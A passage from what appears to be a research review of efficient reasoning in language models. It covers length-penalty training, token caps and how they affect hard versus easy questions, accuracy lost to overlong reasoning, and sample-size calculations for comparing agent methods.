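ALP and CARE maintained or improved accuracy on most of the hard tests. CARE used 38% fewer tokens than the untrained model, but reinforcement learning with no length term cut tokens by 30% on its own, probably because training capped answers at 6,144 tokens. Compared with the model trained that way, CARE used 11% fewer tokens.

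Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, got mixed results from training that penalises low-confidence stretches of text in overlong answers. One version of the training cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers from 6,132 tokens to 1,886. The model solved one more of the 30 AIME problems, but its accuracy on AMC, an easier competition, fell from 72.3% to 66.3%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with another version solved two AIME problems instead of five.

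That second version looked best on Qwen-8B, where it matched or beat the original model on all four benchmarks with 63% fewer tokens. However, Zeng and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, where it scored 33.3%, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts. He and colleagues measured 45.7% on the same competition with a limit of 16,384 tokens, for what appears to be the same model. The shortened model therefore kept up with an original that often ran out of tokens before finishing.

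Other training methods avoided losing accuracy by allowing more reasoning on hard questions. The method in *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) shortened answers to easy problems without reducing accuracy, and improved accuracy on hard problems by lengthening the answers. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model to skip thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and to think more often on harder ones. The trained model did better at every difficulty level than the original model with thinking always on or always off.

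### Token caps by difficulty

A token cap tends to interrupt reasoning more often on hard questions, because they usually need longer reasoning, but it doesn't change how the model reasons. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B's thinking and answer shared a fixed token limit on MATH-500, the loss from cut-off reasoning grew steadily with problem difficulty.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) measured the loss on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. It cut off the reasoning of seven models at 1,500 tokens and had another model, Jev, answer from what was there:

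| Difficulty | Capped | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Middle | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| Hard | 56.1% | 61.0% |

Almost all of the harm occurred on the hard questions. There were only 167 of these, and the researchers, who added this breakdown after their main results, call it exploratory.

Tight token limits can also hurt performance on easy tasks. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026), they reduced accuracy on basic maths by up to 36%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did no better on these problems at higher effort settings.

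### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Cutting reasoning short can also raise accuracy, because models sometimes reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models. They cut each stretch of reasoning at many points and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point with the highest accuracy, and answers given after full reasoning were 9.0 percentage points less accurate than answers given at that point.

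More wasted tokens did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy then fell by only 1.8 points. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 61.4% of the tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Some of these measured losses come from choosing the highest of many noisy estimates, since luck alone will make one point look better than the rest. The 9-point average loss is therefore an upper estimate of what perfect stopping could recover.

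*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports a similar peak in models trained with penalties of different strengths but otherwise matched settings. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and they averaged more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker on Qwen3-1.7B, which did about as well with no penalty as with the best one.

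They also sampled many answers to each problem. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual answers differed from it more often. Longer reasoning could therefore still help a system that takes a majority vote but hurt an agent that acts on a single attempt.

A long answer can still contain underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue Wang and colleagues, who found that models often abandon a line of reasoning too early. Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed approach far more often. Neither a cap nor a higher effort level would necessarily make a model follow an approach through.

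How hard a task is for the particular model also matters. He et al. sampled 64 answers per question and found that answer length made the most difference on questions a model solved 25% to 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. Of the questions a model solved at most 25% of the time, 30% to 41% had no correct answer among the 64 samples. Such questions can't show whether saving effort reduces success, so a test for harm needs hard tasks that the original method sometimes completes.

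### How many tasks a test needs

Many comparisons of agents are too small to detect a moderate loss. If two methods each attempt n separate tasks and both succeed with probability p, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 · √(2p(1 − p) / n)

StreamStop's shopping test had roughly 200 tasks per method and a success rate of 43%. With those figures, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 10 percentage points. Even if both methods scored the same in a single run each, the true success rate of the one that uses less effort could be 10 points lower.

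A result of "no significant difference" is thus weak evidence that a method is safe. A better test starts by naming the largest acceptable loss, d, and asks whether the data rule out anything worse. The number of tasks each method needs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 gives a method whose true loss is d at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a method with no loss an 80% chance. At a 43% success rate, ruling out a 3-point loss takes an n of about 3,400. Ruling out a 10-point loss takes only about 300, because d is squared.

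Running both methods on the same tasks reduces the number. Tasks that both methods solve, or both fail, then say nothing about which is better, so only the share of tasks on which exactly one succeeds adds noise. Call this share D. It replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula:

| Tasks on which exactly one method succeeds | Tasks needed to rule out a 3-point loss |
|---|---|
| 49%, as if the results were unrelated | 3,400 |
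| 20% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 700 |

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the same questions from the US law-school admission test with thinking on and off. On 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with thinking and 93.5% without. Thinking corrected four answers and spoiled none, but with so few changed answers, the 5.2-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Claude Opus 4 had a smaller gap of 2.5 points, but it was measured on 1,037 questions and was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

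Two runs of the same method will have different outcomes on some tasks. Repeating each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it can't show how the methods would do on other tasks. Running 200 tasks ten times each is therefore not equivalent to running 2,000 different tasks once.

If the question is about hard tasks, these numbers apply to the hard tasks alone. In a test where one task in ten is hard, collecting 1,400 hard ones would take 14,000 tasks. Deliberately choosing hard tasks and reporting them separately requires far fewer tasks overall.

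### Why a fixed budget belongs in the comparison

Most studies compare a new method with full reasoning, which shows that the reasoning could be shorter but not that the method works better than a plain cap. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, a tuned cap saved 39% to 80% of the cost on five benchmarks, and average accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points. Saving half the tokens with a one-point loss is therefore not enough to show that a more elaborate method's complexity helps.

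The comparison is fair only if the cap and the adaptive method use about the same number of tokens on the test tasks. Researchers should also choose the cap using separate tasks, since picking the best of several caps after seeing the test results favours the capped baseline.

An adaptive method should outperform the cap on hard tasks, because it can use the tokens it saves on easy ones. If it does no better there with the same total number of tokens, it is not using them where they help. With one model, StreamStop beat the best cap on shopping tasks but not on science tasks.
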